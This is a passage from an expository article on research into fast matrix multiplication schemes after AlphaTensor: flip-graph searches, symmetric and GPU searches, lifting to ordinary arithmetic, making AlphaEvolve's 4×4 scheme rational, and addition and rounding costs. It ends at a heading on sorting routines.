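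The flip graph gave mathematicians something they could study and use on other formats. They can now ask which schemes are connected, how far apart they are and why some parts of the graph are highly symmetric, and Kauers and Moosbauer list several such questions. The mathematician J. M. Landsberg told Mackenzie that AlphaTensor had generated interest in matrix multiplication without advancing scientific knowledge. One could say the same of the 95-multiplication scheme on its own, but not of the theorem about exchanging two terms. In July 2023 the paper on flip graphs received the Distinguished Paper Award at ISSAC, a leading conference on symbolic computation. Announcing the award, the university in Linz (JKU) said the method had "even beat an AI's world record".

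Virginia Vassilevska Williams, who studies the theory of matrix multiplication at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that AlphaTensor was "another tool" and a little overhyped. Kauers was also cautious about what machine learning had shown. He saw the search for schemes as a combinatorial problem, which suits computers with or without human help. He said it would be a "game changer" if machine learning discovered a qualitatively new algorithmic idea.

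## New moves, symmetry and links between sizes

Since 2023, researchers have improved the flip graph search by finding where its random walk gets stuck and then changing the graph. In *Adaptive Flip Graph Algorithm for Matrix Multiplication*, Arai, Ichikawa and Hukushima (2023) report that for 4×4 matrices, the number of multiplications stopped falling however long they ran the walk. They concluded that the walk had entered a part of the graph from which no reduction can be reached.

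For 5×5 matrices, the walk still had the schoolbook method's 125 multiplications after 100 million steps. There is a sequence of flips that leads to fewer, because applying Strassen's method to a 2×2 part of the matrices saves one multiplication. But there are so many possible flips that a random walk is unlikely to make the right ones in the right order.

### The plus transition

Two terms with no common factor were a dead end in the original graph, since no other pair of terms can replace them. Arai and his colleagues at the University of Tokyo replace them with three terms instead, a move they call a *plus transition*:

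A⊗B⊗Γ + A'⊗B'⊗Γ' = A⊗(B+B')⊗Γ + A⊗B'⊗(Γ'−Γ) + (A'−A)⊗B'⊗Γ'

The move is a split followed by a flip. The split divides A'⊗B'⊗Γ' into A⊗B'⊗Γ' and (A'−A)⊗B'⊗Γ'. The first piece shares the factor A with A⊗B⊗Γ, so the two can be flipped. This adds one multiplication to the scheme, but the walk can continue from a scheme that flips alone would not have reached.

The Tokyo group also found a simple rule for choosing splits, which Kauers and Moosbauer had lacked. The program splits off only factors that already occur in the scheme, and only after 5,000 steps without a reduction. The group compared ten walks with this rule and ten without it on 4×4 matrices. The two sets differed little for the first million steps, but then the walks without plus transitions slowed down while the others kept finding reductions.

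Arai and colleagues made progress on the 5×5 search by building up from smaller formats. The program first searches for a good 2×2 scheme and reaches Strassen's seven multiplications. Adding a column to the second matrix requires four more, giving a (2, 2, 3) scheme with 11. The program searches again from there, enlarges the format, and repeats these steps up to (5, 5, 5). With this restriction, the walk found its first reduction after about a hundred steps.

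Together, the two changes produced a scheme for 5×5 matrices with 94 multiplications and one for the format (4, 5, 5) with 73, down from the previous record of 76. Both schemes are valid only mod 2. The search ran on a single processor thread and started from the schoolbook method. It was the first search using flips to beat AlphaTensor's 5×5 result mod 2 without starting from AlphaTensor's scheme.

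### Searching only among symmetric schemes

Moosbauer then worked with Michael Poole, an independent researcher, to reduce the search space. Many of the best known schemes are symmetric, so in *Flip Graphs with Symmetry and New Matrix Multiplication Schemes* they searched only among schemes with a chosen symmetry.

Strassen's scheme is an example. Its symmetry is visible when one writes the third factor of each term with rows and columns exchanged. The product M₁ is then (a₁₁+a₂₂)⊗(b₁₁+b₂₂)⊗(c₁₁+c₂₂). Moving every factor one place to the left, with the first going to the end, leaves this term unchanged. The same operation turns M₃ into M₇, M₇ into M₂, and M₂ back into M₃, and it permutes M₄, M₅ and M₆ among themselves. Mathematicians call this symmetry C₃. Reversing the order of the rows and columns in every factor swaps the two groups of three. Together, the two operations generate a group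 of six symmetries, C₃×Z₂, which fixes M₁ and permutes the other six products as a single family.

In a symmetric flip graph, a flip of two terms also applies the corresponding flips to all their mirror images, so the scheme stays correct and symmetric. The program needs to store only one term from each family of mirror images, and it performed between one and six billion flips per minute.

Symmetric moves never change the fixed terms, so the researchers have to choose these before the search begins. For 2×2 matrices they choose (a₁₁+a₂₂)⊗(b₁₁+b₂₂)⊗(c₁₁+c₂₂). This term expands into eight products, only two of which appear in the schoolbook method. The starting scheme therefore consists of this term, six terms that cancel the unwanted products, and the six remaining schoolbook products, for a total of 13 multiplications, five more than the schoolbook method. One symmetric flip and one symmetric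 reduction are still enough to reach Strassen's scheme, because the reduction removes six terms at once. In the ordinary flip graph, the route from the schoolbook method to Strassen's scheme has eight steps.

For 5×5 matrices, Moosbauer and Poole used C₃ symmetry and found a scheme with 93 multiplications within minutes on a laptop. It has three fixed terms and 30 families of three. For 6×6 matrices, they used C₃×Z₂ symmetry and found a scheme with 153 multiplications in about 80 hours of processor time. It has three fixed terms and 25 families of six. The search ran mod 2, but they could lift both schemes to whole numbers. The previous records in ordinary arithmetic were 97 and 160. The 6×6 record came from splitting the task into four smaller ones with 40 multiplications each.

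The 6×6 result also involved some reading by the researchers. They first used a single fixed term that contained the whole diagonal, and the search stopped at 157. Many of the schemes with 157 multiplications contained the same family of six terms, which stood out because its factors used only diagonal entries. Multiplying this out, Moosbauer and Poole saw that the fixed term and the family, seven terms in all, could be replaced by three:

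- (a₁₁+a₂₂)⊗(b₁₁+b₂₂)⊗(c₁₁+c₂₂)
- (a₃₃+a₄₄)⊗(b₃₃+b₄₄)⊗(c₃₃+c₄₄)
- (a₅₅+a₆₆)⊗(b₅₅+b₆₆)⊗(c₅₅+c₆₆)

This brought the count to 153. The program could not have made this change because none of its moves affects a fixed term. Once the researchers knew which fixed terms to use, the program also found schemes with 153 multiplications from scratch.

Restricting the search to symmetric schemes excludes all others. For 4×4 matrices, the symmetric search found no scheme with fewer than 49 multiplications, although schemes with 47 exist mod 2. From some starting points, the search also cannot reach certain symmetric schemes. Under C₃×Z₂, any move that would create Strassen's fixed term creates six copies of it, which cancel mod 2, so a walk that starts without this term never reaches Strassen's scheme. Moosbauer and Poole describe the choice of a starting point as mostly trial and error.

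### How close these schemes are to Strassen's exponent

Suppose a scheme multiplies n×n matrices with r multiplications. Applying it recursively to blocks for k levels multiplies matrices of size N = nᵏ with rᵏ multiplications. Since rᵏ equals N raised to the power log r / log n, the method's exponent is log r / log n. For Strassen's scheme it is log 7 / log 2, or about 2.8074. An n×n scheme has a lower exponent than Strassen's if r is smaller than about n^2.8074.

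| Matrices | n^2.8074 | Multiplications needed to beat Strassen | Exponent at that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 91.68 | 91 | 2.803 |
| 6×6 | 152.95 | 152 | 2.804 |
| 7×7 | 235.77 | 235 | 2.806 |

The 6×6 scheme with 153 multiplications has an exponent of 2.8075, just above Strassen's 2.8074, and would beat it with one fewer multiplication. The 5×5 scheme with 93 would need two fewer.

### Moving between formats

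The results so far showed that the outcome of a walk depends heavily on its starting point. In *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication*, Kauers and Wood (2025) therefore joined the flip graphs of all formats into one network, the *meta flip graph*, so that a good scheme for one format can serve as a starting point for another. The network has two new kinds of link. An *extension* adds a row or column and computes the new entries by the schoolbook rule, as the Tokyo group had done. A *projection* removes a row or column by setting its entries to zero, and any term that becomes zero is removed. For example, a projection can turn a scheme of format (2, 2, 3) into one of format (2, 2, 2).

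Kauers and Wood followed 1,245 routes through the formats, starting from 2×2 matrices. These improved only three records, each by one multiplication. Starting from the symmetric 5×5 and 6×6 schemes worked better. Some of the successful routes passed through schemes that used more multiplications than the best known. One led to a new record of 123 multiplications for the format (4, 6, 7) through a (4, 6, 6) scheme with 106, although a scheme with 105 was already known.

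The most productive variant joined two schemes of any suitable sizes, instead of adding one row or column at a time. For the format (3, 4, 6), the record was 56 multiplications. Extending a (3, 4, 5) scheme by one column and searching from there only matched it. Joining two copies of a (3, 2, 6) scheme gave a starting point with 60 multiplications, which the search reduced to 54. Kauers and Wood do not explain why the scheme that started with more multiplications ended with fewer.

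Altogether they improved 28 formats, none of them square. The largest improvements removed nine multiplications, for example from 159 to 150 for (5, 6, 7). Three of the 28 improvements work only mod 2, and seven others require fractions.

Kauers and Wood also started searches from AlphaEvolve's new schemes. Four of the 13 schemes were unusable because their coefficients include ½, which has no counterpart mod 2. The other nine led to improvements, but searches that had not started from AlphaEvolve's schemes also found all of these improvements. Flip graph searches therefore did not need AlphaEvolve's schemes the way they had needed AlphaTensor's 5×5 scheme in 2022.

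### Searching with −1, 0 and 1

Kauers and Wood also searched mod 3 and mod 5, where ½ does exist, so that they could use AlphaEvolve's schemes with ½, but they found no new records. Perminov (2025), in *Fast Matrix Multiplication via Ternary Meta Flip Graphs*, instead searched in ordinary arithmetic and allowed only the coefficients −1, 0 and 1. Every scheme found this way is valid for ordinary numbers without conversion and needs no multiplications by constants. But each coefficient has three possible values, so it no longer fits in a single bit, and the program must prevent sums such as 1 + 1 from leaving the permitted range.

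Perminov ran the search on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that carries out the same instructions on many pieces of data at once. The program alternates between random walks on a large population of schemes and steps that extend, project, join or multiply them. It set records for three formats and matched the best known rank for 32 others, eight of which had previously needed fractions. It also improved 30 formats mod 2. Perminov could not find a version with these coefficients for 72 of 164 known schemes.

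*Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (Perminov, 2026) presents a second program, which runs on ordinary processors. It typically ran for a week at a time on a 20-core workstation, found one to five improvements a day, and raised the number of ranks improved in the study to 79. One of the new schemes multiplies a 4×4 matrix by a 4×10 matrix with 115 multiplications. Nesting its three orientations gives a scheme that multiplies two 160×160 matrices with 115³ multiplications, for an exponent of 2.8048, slightly below Strassen's.

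Perminov also noticed that the number of pairs of terms sharing a factor roughly indicates how much further a scheme can be improved. Further search almost always removed more multiplications from schemes with 60 to 120 such pairs. A low count proves little, since some schemes with few pairs may still be far from the optimum but hard to improve with flips. Nobody has proved a connection, but the count can help a person or a program choose which schemes to spend time on.

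Shared factors also help when combining schemes of different sizes, as Perminov (2026) explains in *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product*. Normally, using a scheme with 14 multiplications inside one with 20 takes 20 × 14 = 280 multiplications. But in one (2, 3, 4) scheme with 20 terms, eight of the terms form four pairs, each sharing a first factor. When the entries are blocks, each pair multiplies one block by two others. Placing those two side by side gives a single wider product, which here takes 26 multiplications instead of 2 × 14 = 28. The total is then 12 × 14 + 4 × 26 = 272. Using this construction, due to Smith and Sedoglavic, and further flip graph searches, Perminov improved 207 formats. By June 2026, 52 small formats had an exponent below Strassen's.

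### A billion steps per second

In *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F₂* (2026), Medley, Gokul and colleagues sped up the random walk. Its slowest part is finding two terms that share a factor. Earlier programs look them up in a table, which suits ordinary processors but not GPUs. The new program splits the terms among groups of 32 threads and uses a built-in instruction that lets all 32 compare their values at once. For 7×7 matrices it makes just over a billion steps per second, about 380 times as many as Perminov's program on the same GPU and 620 times as many as Kauers and Moosbauer's on one processor core.

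The program can also look at larger groups of terms. When up to five terms share a factor, the threads test every combination of their other factors and remove a term if some combination adds up to zero. Other recent programs skip these general reductions to save time. On 4×4 matrices, they nearly halved the average time to get from 64 multiplications to 47, from 78 seconds to 40. For larger matrices, such groups are too rare to make a difference.

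More steps do not bring a proportionate improvement in rank. Medley and colleagues compared one GPU with 88 ordinary processor cores, which cost about as much to rent, by estimating what the cores would achieve in five minutes with Kauers and Moosbauer's program. The GPU did better on 6×6 matrices, averaging 205.5 multiplications against 215, but slightly worse on 5×5 matrices, averaging 108.2 against 107.1.

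None of these short runs came near a record for the larger sizes. The new record for 7×7 matrices mod 2, 245 multiplications, came from a long automatic run that kept restarting from the best schemes it had found. The team did not record the run's settings or duration and makes no claim about how much computation the discovery took. Anyone can still verify the scheme, because the paper prints it with a short checking program.

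| Matrices | Multiplications | Arithmetic | Date | Found by | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 95 | mod 2 | October 2022 | Kauers and Moosbauer | flips from AlphaTensor's scheme |
| 5×5 | 97 | any | December 2022 | Kauers and Moosbauer | flips from the schoolbook method |
| 5×5 | 94 | mod 2 | December 2023 | Arai and colleagues | plus transitions, building up from small formats |
| 5×5 | 93 | any | February 2025 | Moosbauer and Poole | symmetric flip graph, C₃ |
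| 6×6 | 160 | any | 2013 | Smirnov | combination of smaller schemes |
| 6×6 | 153 | any | February 2025 | Moosbauer and Poole | symmetric flip graph, C₃×Z₂ |
| 7×7 | 250 | any | 2017 | Sedoglavic | combination of smaller schemes |
| 7×7 | 248 | mod 2 | November 2025 | Perminov | GPU search |
| 7×7 | 245 | mod 2 | September 2026 | Medley and colleagues | faster GPU search |

In September 2026, Medley and colleagues still gave 93 as the record for 5×5 matrices and mentioned no later improvement for 6×6. So searching at a billion steps per second has not yet produced better results than the symmetric search, which found its 5×5 scheme on a laptop. The team lists a GPU version of the symmetric flip graph among its next projects.

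### Whether a walk can reach every scheme

Adding moves also raises the question of whether a walk can get from any scheme to any other. Kauers and Moosbauer had proved that it can if it may also follow reductions backwards. Arai and colleagues proved that, mod 2, flips, reductions and plus transitions are enough. Their proof goes through the terms of the target scheme one at a time, turning a term of the current scheme into each, and then breaks the leftover terms into pieces that cancel.

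Medley and colleagues found a gap in this argument. A plus transition changes both of the terms it uses, so changing a later term can spoil an earlier one that already matches the target. They describe a case where this is unavoidable. Only two terms still need to change, but they can't be used together because they share two factors, and the Tokyo group's plus transition requires all three factors to differ. Each can only be paired with a term that already matches the target.

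The theorem is nevertheless true, and the new proof does not even need reductions. It uses a simpler plus move, which performs the split but not the flip, and the fact that two copies of the same term add up to zero mod 2. Let S be the current scheme and S' the target:

1. Flips and plus moves can add two copies of any term to a scheme. Do this for every term of S', which gives S together with two copies of S'.
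2. The terms of S add up to the matrix multiplication tensor, and so do the terms of S'. Mod 2, S and one copy of S' therefore add up to zero.
3. Break the terms of S and of that copy into terms with a single entry in each factor. Each of these now occurs an even number of times, and flips can delete them in pairs.
4. What remains is the other copy of S'.

The route in this proof is far too long to be useful in a search. Going from the schoolbook method for 7×7 matrices to the scheme with 245 multiplications would require passing through schemes with at least 343 + 2 × 245 = 833 terms. The theorem guarantees that every scheme can be reached, but not that a walk staying within a few multiplications of the record can reach it.

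The gap went unreported for almost three years. Moosbauer and Poole cited the result during that time, and *Faster Algorithms for Structured Matrix Multiplication via Flip Graph Search* also treats connectivity with plus transitions as established. The gap affected no records, because each scheme is checked separately using the Brent equations. A proof written for human readers has no such automatic check unless someone translates it into a form a computer can verify.

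Another way to study the method is to apply it to a problem that mathematicians understand better. *Flip Graphs for Polynomial Multiplication* (2025) does this in order to learn about flip graphs, not about polynomials. The simplest example is the product of a₀ + a₁x and b₀ + b₁x. The schoolbook method takes four multiplications, while a method that Anatoly Karatsuba found in 1960 takes three. Writing c₀, c₁ and c₂ for the three coefficients of the result, the schoolbook method is

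a₀⊗b₀⊗c₀ + a₀⊗b₁⊗c₁ + a₁⊗b₀⊗c₁ + a₁⊗b₁⊗c₂

Flipping the two terms that contain a₀ gives a₀⊗(b₀+b₁)⊗c₁ and a₀⊗b₀⊗(c₀−c₁). Flipping the two that contain a₁ gives a₁⊗(b₀+b₁)⊗c₁ and a₁⊗b₁⊗(c₂−c₁). The first terms of the two results have the same second and third factors, so they merge into (a₀+a₁)⊗(b₀+b₁)⊗c₁, which leaves Karatsuba's three multiplications. In this small case, it is easy to see that both flips are chosen to produce the factor b₀+b₁.

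## Rewriting a scheme for other number systems and for practical use

A scheme that is valid only mod 2 gives wrong results for ordinary numbers. AlphaEvolve's scheme for 4×4 matrices gives correct results, but each of its 48 complex multiplications takes three or four ordinary ones. Mathematicians try to extend mod 2 schemes to whole numbers or fractions by Hensel lifting, and they can sometimes remove complex coefficients with an *isotropy*, or change of basis.

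### Lifting a scheme step by step

The zeros and ones of a mod 2 scheme satisfy the Brent equations up to multiples of 2. Kauers and Moosbauer tried to correct their schemes so that the equations hold up to multiples of 4, then 8, then 16, and so on.

Suppose a scheme is already correct mod 2ˢ. To make it correct mod 2ˢ⁺¹, replace each coefficient α by α + 2ˢx, each β by β + 2ˢy and each γ by γ + 2ˢz, where every x, y and z is an unknown 0 or 1. One product in a Brent equation then becomes

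(α + 2ˢx)(β + 2ˢy)(γ + 2ˢz) = αβγ + 2ˢ(xβγ + αyγ + αβz) + further terms.

The further terms contain at least two unknowns, so they are multiples of 2²ˢ and equal zero mod 2ˢ⁺¹. The old products αβγ add up to the required 0 or 1 plus some multiple of 2ˢ, say 2ˢe. Dividing by 2ˢ leaves the condition that e plus the sum of all the xβγ + αyγ + αβz is even. Unlike the cubic Brent equations, these conditions are linear in the unknowns, so a computer can solve them all together or prove that they have no solution.

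Strassen's scheme with every minus sign changed to a plus is a small example. It is correct mod 2, but c₁₁ contains an unwanted 2a₂₂b₂₂. The table gives the relevant coefficients and the corrections that affect this equation. A correction matters only if the other two coefficients in its row are both 1.

| Product | a₂₂ | b₂₂ | In c₁₁ | αβγ | Corrections that matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | x₁, y₁, z₁ |
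| M₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| M₃ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |
| M₄ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | y₄ |
| M₅ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | x₅ |
| M₆ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| M₇ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | x₇, y₇, z₇ |

The products add up to 2 where the equation requires 0, so e = 1 and the eight corrections must have an odd sum. One solution is x₇ = 1 with the other seven equal to 0. This changes the coefficient of a₂₂ in M₇ from 1 to 3, and the total becomes 1 + 3 = 4, which is 0 mod 4. The full system has 64 such conditions and 84 unknowns.

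Mod 4, the number 3 is the same as −1, so the correction has restored one of Strassen's minus signs. The next steps can turn this coefficient into 7 mod 8 and 15 mod 16. Each value is one less than its modulus, which suggests that the true coefficient is −1. Whole numbers can also stand for fractions. Mod 16, 11 stands for ⅓, because 3 × 11 = 33 leaves a remainder of 1. A standard procedure called rational reconstruction finds a simple fraction that fits the final remainder. Kauers and Moosbauer continued to mod 2¹⁰⁰, further than most schemes needed, and then tested the reconstructed coefficients in the Brent equations.

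### What a failed lift proves

Kauers and Moosbauer had more than 100,000 schemes that multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, and more than 30,000 that multiply 5×5 matrices with 95. None of them lifts even to mod 4. Lifting worked for a 5×5 scheme with 97 multiplications and for some (4, 4, 5) schemes with 62, but for no (4, 4, 5) scheme with 60.

If the first step fails, the linear system has no solution, so no scheme that is correct mod 4 reduces to the given one mod 2. This also rules out any scheme that reduces to it and whose coefficients are whole numbers or fractions with odd denominators. Failure at a later step doesn't rule out such schemes, because the program picks one solution at each step and a different earlier choice might have allowed it to continue.

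Even 100,000 failures at the first step do not prove that 4×4 matrices need more than 47 multiplications in ordinary arithmetic, because other mod 2 schemes with 47 multiplications may lift. Lifting also cannot produce a scheme that contains ½, because ½ has no counterpart modulo any power of 2. AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme contains halves and complex numbers, so making it rational required a different method.

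### How an isotropy changes a scheme

An isotropy uses three invertible matrices U, V and W. For the format (n, m, p), their sizes are n×n, m×m and p×p. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write its effect on a term as

A⊗B⊗Γ → (U⁻ᵀAVᵀ) ⊗ (V⁻ᵀBWᵀ) ⊗ (W⁻ᵀΓUᵀ).

The superscript ᵀ exchanges the rows and columns of a matrix, and ⁻ᵀ also inverts it. In this formula, Γ itself has its rows and columns exchanged. Applying the isotropy to every term gives a correct scheme of the same rank, as any change of basis does. A scheme's *orbit* is the set of all schemes that isotropies can produce from it. Hans de Groote proved in 1978 that, for 2×2 matrices, a single orbit contains every scheme with seven multiplications.

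The coefficients can look very different within an orbit. Dumas and colleagues demonstrate this by making Strassen's scheme complex. They take V and W to be identity matrices, which change nothing, and let U have 1 and i on its diagonal, where i is the square root of −1. This multiplies the second row of A by −i and the second row of the result by i. Two of the seven terms become

- (a₁₁ − i·a₂₂) ⊗ (b₁₁ + b₂₂) ⊗ (c₁₁ + i·c₂₂)
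- (a₁₂ + i·a₂₂) ⊗ (b₂₁ + b₂₂) ⊗ c₁₁

The scheme is still correct because (−i) · i = 1. This version uses complex numbers, but the scheme does not need them, because applying the inverse isotropy removes them.

### Making AlphaEvolve's scheme rational

In June 2025, a month after DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, Dumas and colleagues showed that its 48-multiplication scheme has an equivalent with only rational coefficients. They found it using the scheme's *stabilizer*, the group of isotropies that only rearrange its terms. For Strassen's scheme, one such isotropy reverses the order of the rows and columns.

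For AlphaEvolve's scheme, Dumas and colleagues worked with a group of 32 isotropies, all of which are combinations of four. The group divides the 48 terms into two families. The three coefficient matrices of each term all have matrix rank 2 in one family, which has 16 terms, and matrix rank 1 in the other, which has 32. Applying the group to one term from each family, which they call a seed, produces the entire scheme.

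This structure reduces the problem of removing the complex numbers to six conditions. Suppose an isotropy g turns a seed τ into another term g(τ). Applying a further isotropy ρ to that term gives

ρ(g(τ)) = (ρgρ⁻¹)(ρ(τ)).

If ρ makes a seed rational and ρgρ⁻¹ is rational too, the resulting term must be rational. It is therefore enough to find a ρ that works for the two seeds and the four generating isotropies. The one that Dumas and colleagues found leaves W as the identity, and the entries of U and V are all 0, ±1 or ±i. One of the terms in the resulting scheme is

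(−a₁₄ + a₂₄ + a₃₄ + a₄₄) ⊗ (b₂₂ − b₄₂) ⊗ (c₁₂ − c₁₄ − c₃₂ + c₃₄)/2.

The rational scheme works in any number system that contains ½. That includes the fractions and arithmetic mod 3 or mod 5, but not arithmetic mod 2.

Dumas and colleagues also converted AlphaEvolve's scheme for the format (3, 4, 7) to rational coefficients. The scheme uses 63 multiplications, down from the previous record of 66. The three matrices of the isotropy used here are diagonal, with entries 1 and i on the diagonal. They only multiply some rows and columns by i or −i, so the scheme didn't need complex numbers, just as the altered version of Strassen's scheme didn't.

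The two seeds and four isotropies describe the 48-multiplication scheme much more briefly than a list of its terms does, but they do not explain why it exists. Dumas and colleagues write that little is known about such stabilizers and that their structural origins remain unclear. Other researchers have used symmetry to derive Strassen's scheme, and Sedoglavic used it to derive Laderman's. A similar derivation of the 48-multiplication scheme would have to explain where its seeds and symmetries come from.

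### A test for rational and whole-number versions

Dumas and colleagues found their isotropies partly by educated guesses. In *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026) replaced the guesses with a calculation that can also prove that no rational equivalent exists, which a failed search by guessing could not do.

For each term, they multiply the three coefficient matrices to obtain a square matrix M = ABΓ. An isotropy turns M into XMX⁻¹, where X = U⁻ᵀ, because V and W cancel. If it makes the scheme rational, then XMX⁻¹ must be rational for every term, so replacing i with −i throughout must leave it unchanged. Writing a bar for this replacement gives

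XMX⁻¹ = X̄M̄X̄⁻¹, and therefore SM = M̄S, where S = X̄⁻¹X.

The same S must work for all terms and satisfy SS̄ = I, where I is the identity matrix. The equations SM = M̄S are linear, so a computer can solve them. If no suitable S exists, the scheme has no rational equivalent. If one exists, a second linear calculation gives X. The products BΓA and ΓAB give the other two matrices in the same way.

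For AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme, there is only one S up to scaling, with nonzero entries 1, i, i and 1 on the diagonal from top right to bottom left. Uniqueness matters because A, B and Γ may not each be rational even when the products ABΓ are. Moran and colleagues prove that, when S is unique up to scaling, the calculation finds a rational version if there is one. S was unique in every case they examined, and they leave open what happens when it is not.

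The test also works for coefficients with other square roots. For example, it shows that every equivalent form of Alexey Smirnov's scheme for multiplying a 4×4 matrix by a 4×9 matrix with 104 multiplications requires √161.

Moran and colleagues show that some schemes have no equivalent with whole-number coefficients. They use the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which does not change when M becomes XMX⁻¹. In a whole-number scheme, every M and every product of M's has a whole-number trace. In AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme, the trace of each M is 1 or 2, but two of these matrices have a product with trace ½, so the scheme has no whole-number equivalent. The (3, 4, 7) scheme has none either, because one of its M's has a fractional trace.

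The trace of ½ also rules out equivalent schemes whose coefficients have only odd denominators, since adding and multiplying such fractions never produces an even denominator. A search mod 2 followed by lifting therefore could not have found AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme or any equivalent of it. A different scheme with 48 multiplications might still have whole-number coefficients.

### What was new about 48 multiplications

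Novikov and colleagues presented the scheme as the first improvement in 56 years on Strassen's method for 4×4 complex matrices. However, Abraham Waksman had published a method in 1970 that multiplies two 4×4 matrices of numbers with 46 multiplications, and Andreas Rosowski published another in 2019 that does so without division.

These methods build on an identity that Shmuel Winograd published in 1968:

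a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

The right-hand side has three multiplications instead of two, but a matrix product can reuse two of them, because a₁a₂ depends only on a row of A and b₁b₂ only on a column of B. For 4×4 matrices, each of the 16 entries needs two products that can't be reused, which makes 32. The reusable products add eight for the rows and eight for the columns, for a total of 48. Winograd had therefore reached AlphaEvolve's count for matrices of numbers in 1968, and Waksman's refinement saves two more multiplications.

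These methods do not compete with Strassen's on large matrices because they swap factors. Multiplying out the brackets gives b₂a₂, while the left-hand side needs a₂b₂. The two are equal for numbers but usually differ for blocks. Strassen's method and AlphaEvolve's scheme never swap the factors, so they also work on blocks. AlphaEvolve's scheme improved on the record of 49 multiplications for methods that work on blocks. Applying the scheme repeatedly lowers the exponent from Strassen's 2.807 to 2.7925.

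AlphaEvolve was probably not the first to reach 48 in this sense either. Dumas and colleagues note that Igor Kaporin had announced a similar result in November 2024, in a paper on solving the Brent equations numerically with complex coefficients. Moran and colleagues tested a complex 48-multiplication scheme by Kaporin and found that it has no equivalent with real coefficients. They cite a different 2024 paper of his, but Dumas and colleagues apply the finding to the scheme announced in November. AlphaEvolve's scheme has a real equivalent, so no isotropy can turn the scheme Moran and colleagues tested into AlphaEvolve's.

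Kaporin's work therefore appears to have come first for complex 4×4 matrices. AlphaEvolve found a scheme in a different orbit, and Dumas and colleagues showed that this orbit contains a scheme without complex numbers.

### Reducing the additions

The exponent depends only on the number of multiplications, but a program also has to carry out the additions. Suppose a 4×4 scheme uses 48 multiplications and q other operations, such as additions and halvings. For n×n matrices, the cost is then

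T(n) = 48·T(n/4) + q·(n/4)²,

because each of the q operations acts on a whole block with (n/4)² entries. Continuing down to single numbers gives

T(n) = (1 + q/32)·n^2.7925 − (q/32)·n²,

where 32 is 48 − 16. A direct calculation of the sums in the rational scheme takes 1,216 operations and gives a leading coefficient of 39. Dumas and colleagues reduced this with PLinOpt, a program that looks for partial results that several sums can share. For example, it computes a₁₃ + a₂₄ once and uses it in three later steps. Their final version needs 315 operations, so the leading coefficient is 1 + 315/32 = 347/32, or about 10.84.

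The same calculation for 2×2 schemes divides the number of additions by 7 − 4 = 3. Strassen's original method uses 18 additions, and Winograd's later variant uses 15.

| Scheme | Multiplications | Other operations | Leading coefficient | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strassen's method | 7 | 18 | 7 | 2.8074 |
| Winograd's variant | 7 | 15 | 6 | 2.8074 |
| Rational 4×4 scheme, 2025 | 48 | 315 | 10.84 | 2.7925 |
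| More accurate 4×4 scheme, 2026 | 48 | 284 | 9.875 | 2.7925 |

Two rounds of Winograd's variant multiply matrices split into a 4×4 grid of blocks with 49 block multiplications and 165 block additions. Used once, the first rational scheme saves one multiplication but needs 150 more of the other operations. Multiplying two b×b blocks by the schoolbook rule takes about 2b³ operations, and adding them takes b². The scheme therefore uses fewer operations overall only when 2b exceeds 150, which means matrices larger than about 300×300. Even then it saves at most one multiplication in 49, or about 2%. This estimate leaves out the time a computer spends moving data in and out of memory. Dumas and colleagues say that an efficient program still requires work on the order in which operations run and how they use memory.

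They also give a version with a leading coefficient of 7, which uses an *alternative basis*, an idea from Elaye Karstadt and Oded Schwartz. One of the 48 sums of entries of A is the difference of two others, so 47 sums determine all 48. The algorithm converts A to these 47 sums at every level before the main calculation begins, and it treats B and the result similarly. Each level of the main calculation then needs only six additions. The number of operations in the conversion grows like n^2.777, which for very large matrices is negligible compared with the main calculation's n^2.7925.

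However, these exponents are so close that the matrices would have to be enormous. Summing the operation counts from Dumas and colleagues shows that the alternative basis reduces the total by less than 2% for 1,024×1,024 matrices, compared with the ordinary 315-operation version. At that size, the effective coefficient is still above 10, and it approaches 7 only for matrices too large for anyone to multiply in practice.

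Reducing additions is worthwhile for other formats too. The scheme for 3×3 matrices with 23 multiplications and 56 additions has a leading coefficient of 1 + 56/(23 − 9) = 5.

### Reducing rounding errors

Computers usually store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation. Fast schemes are more sensitive to rounding than the schoolbook rule because they add unwanted products and subtract them later. If those products are large, their rounding errors can remain after the products cancel. Two schemes from the same orbit give identical results in exact arithmetic but may differ in how much they magnify rounding errors.

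Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, searched the orbit of their first rational scheme for a more accurate one. They first minimised a number that measures how strongly the coefficients can magnify errors. Then they looked for schemes with more zero coefficients by taking a random walk that used only isotropies preserving this number. The scheme they chose needs 284 operations besides the 48 multiplications, down from 315 in the first version.

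The paper nevertheless describes the new scheme as needing slightly more arithmetic, because it takes the older scheme's leading coefficient to be 262/32, or about 8.19. The July 2026 revision of the earlier paper gives that coefficient as 347/32 and says only that preliminary results suggest 262/32 may be achievable.

The table compares how quickly the error bounds for the four schemes grow with n. Each bound limits the largest error in any entry of the result. The two columns use different measures of the size of the input matrices, so their figures cannot be compared with each other.

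| Scheme | Inputs measured by the root of the sum of squares | Inputs measured by the largest entry |
|---|---|---|
| Strassen's method | n^2.772 | n^3.585 |
| More accurate 2×2 variant, 2024 | n^2.577 | n^4.128 |
| Rational 4×4 scheme, 2025 | n^2.628 | n^4.085 |
| More accurate 4×4 scheme, 2026 | n^2.335 | n^3.605 |

The new scheme has the best limit of the four by the first measure, but Strassen's method is still slightly ahead by the second, which most earlier studies used. Dumas and colleagues therefore also measured actual errors on matrices of normally distributed random numbers. The schemes' ranking matched the first measure, and the new scheme was almost always the most accurate.

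## Sorting routines: explaining and beating AlphaDev's code

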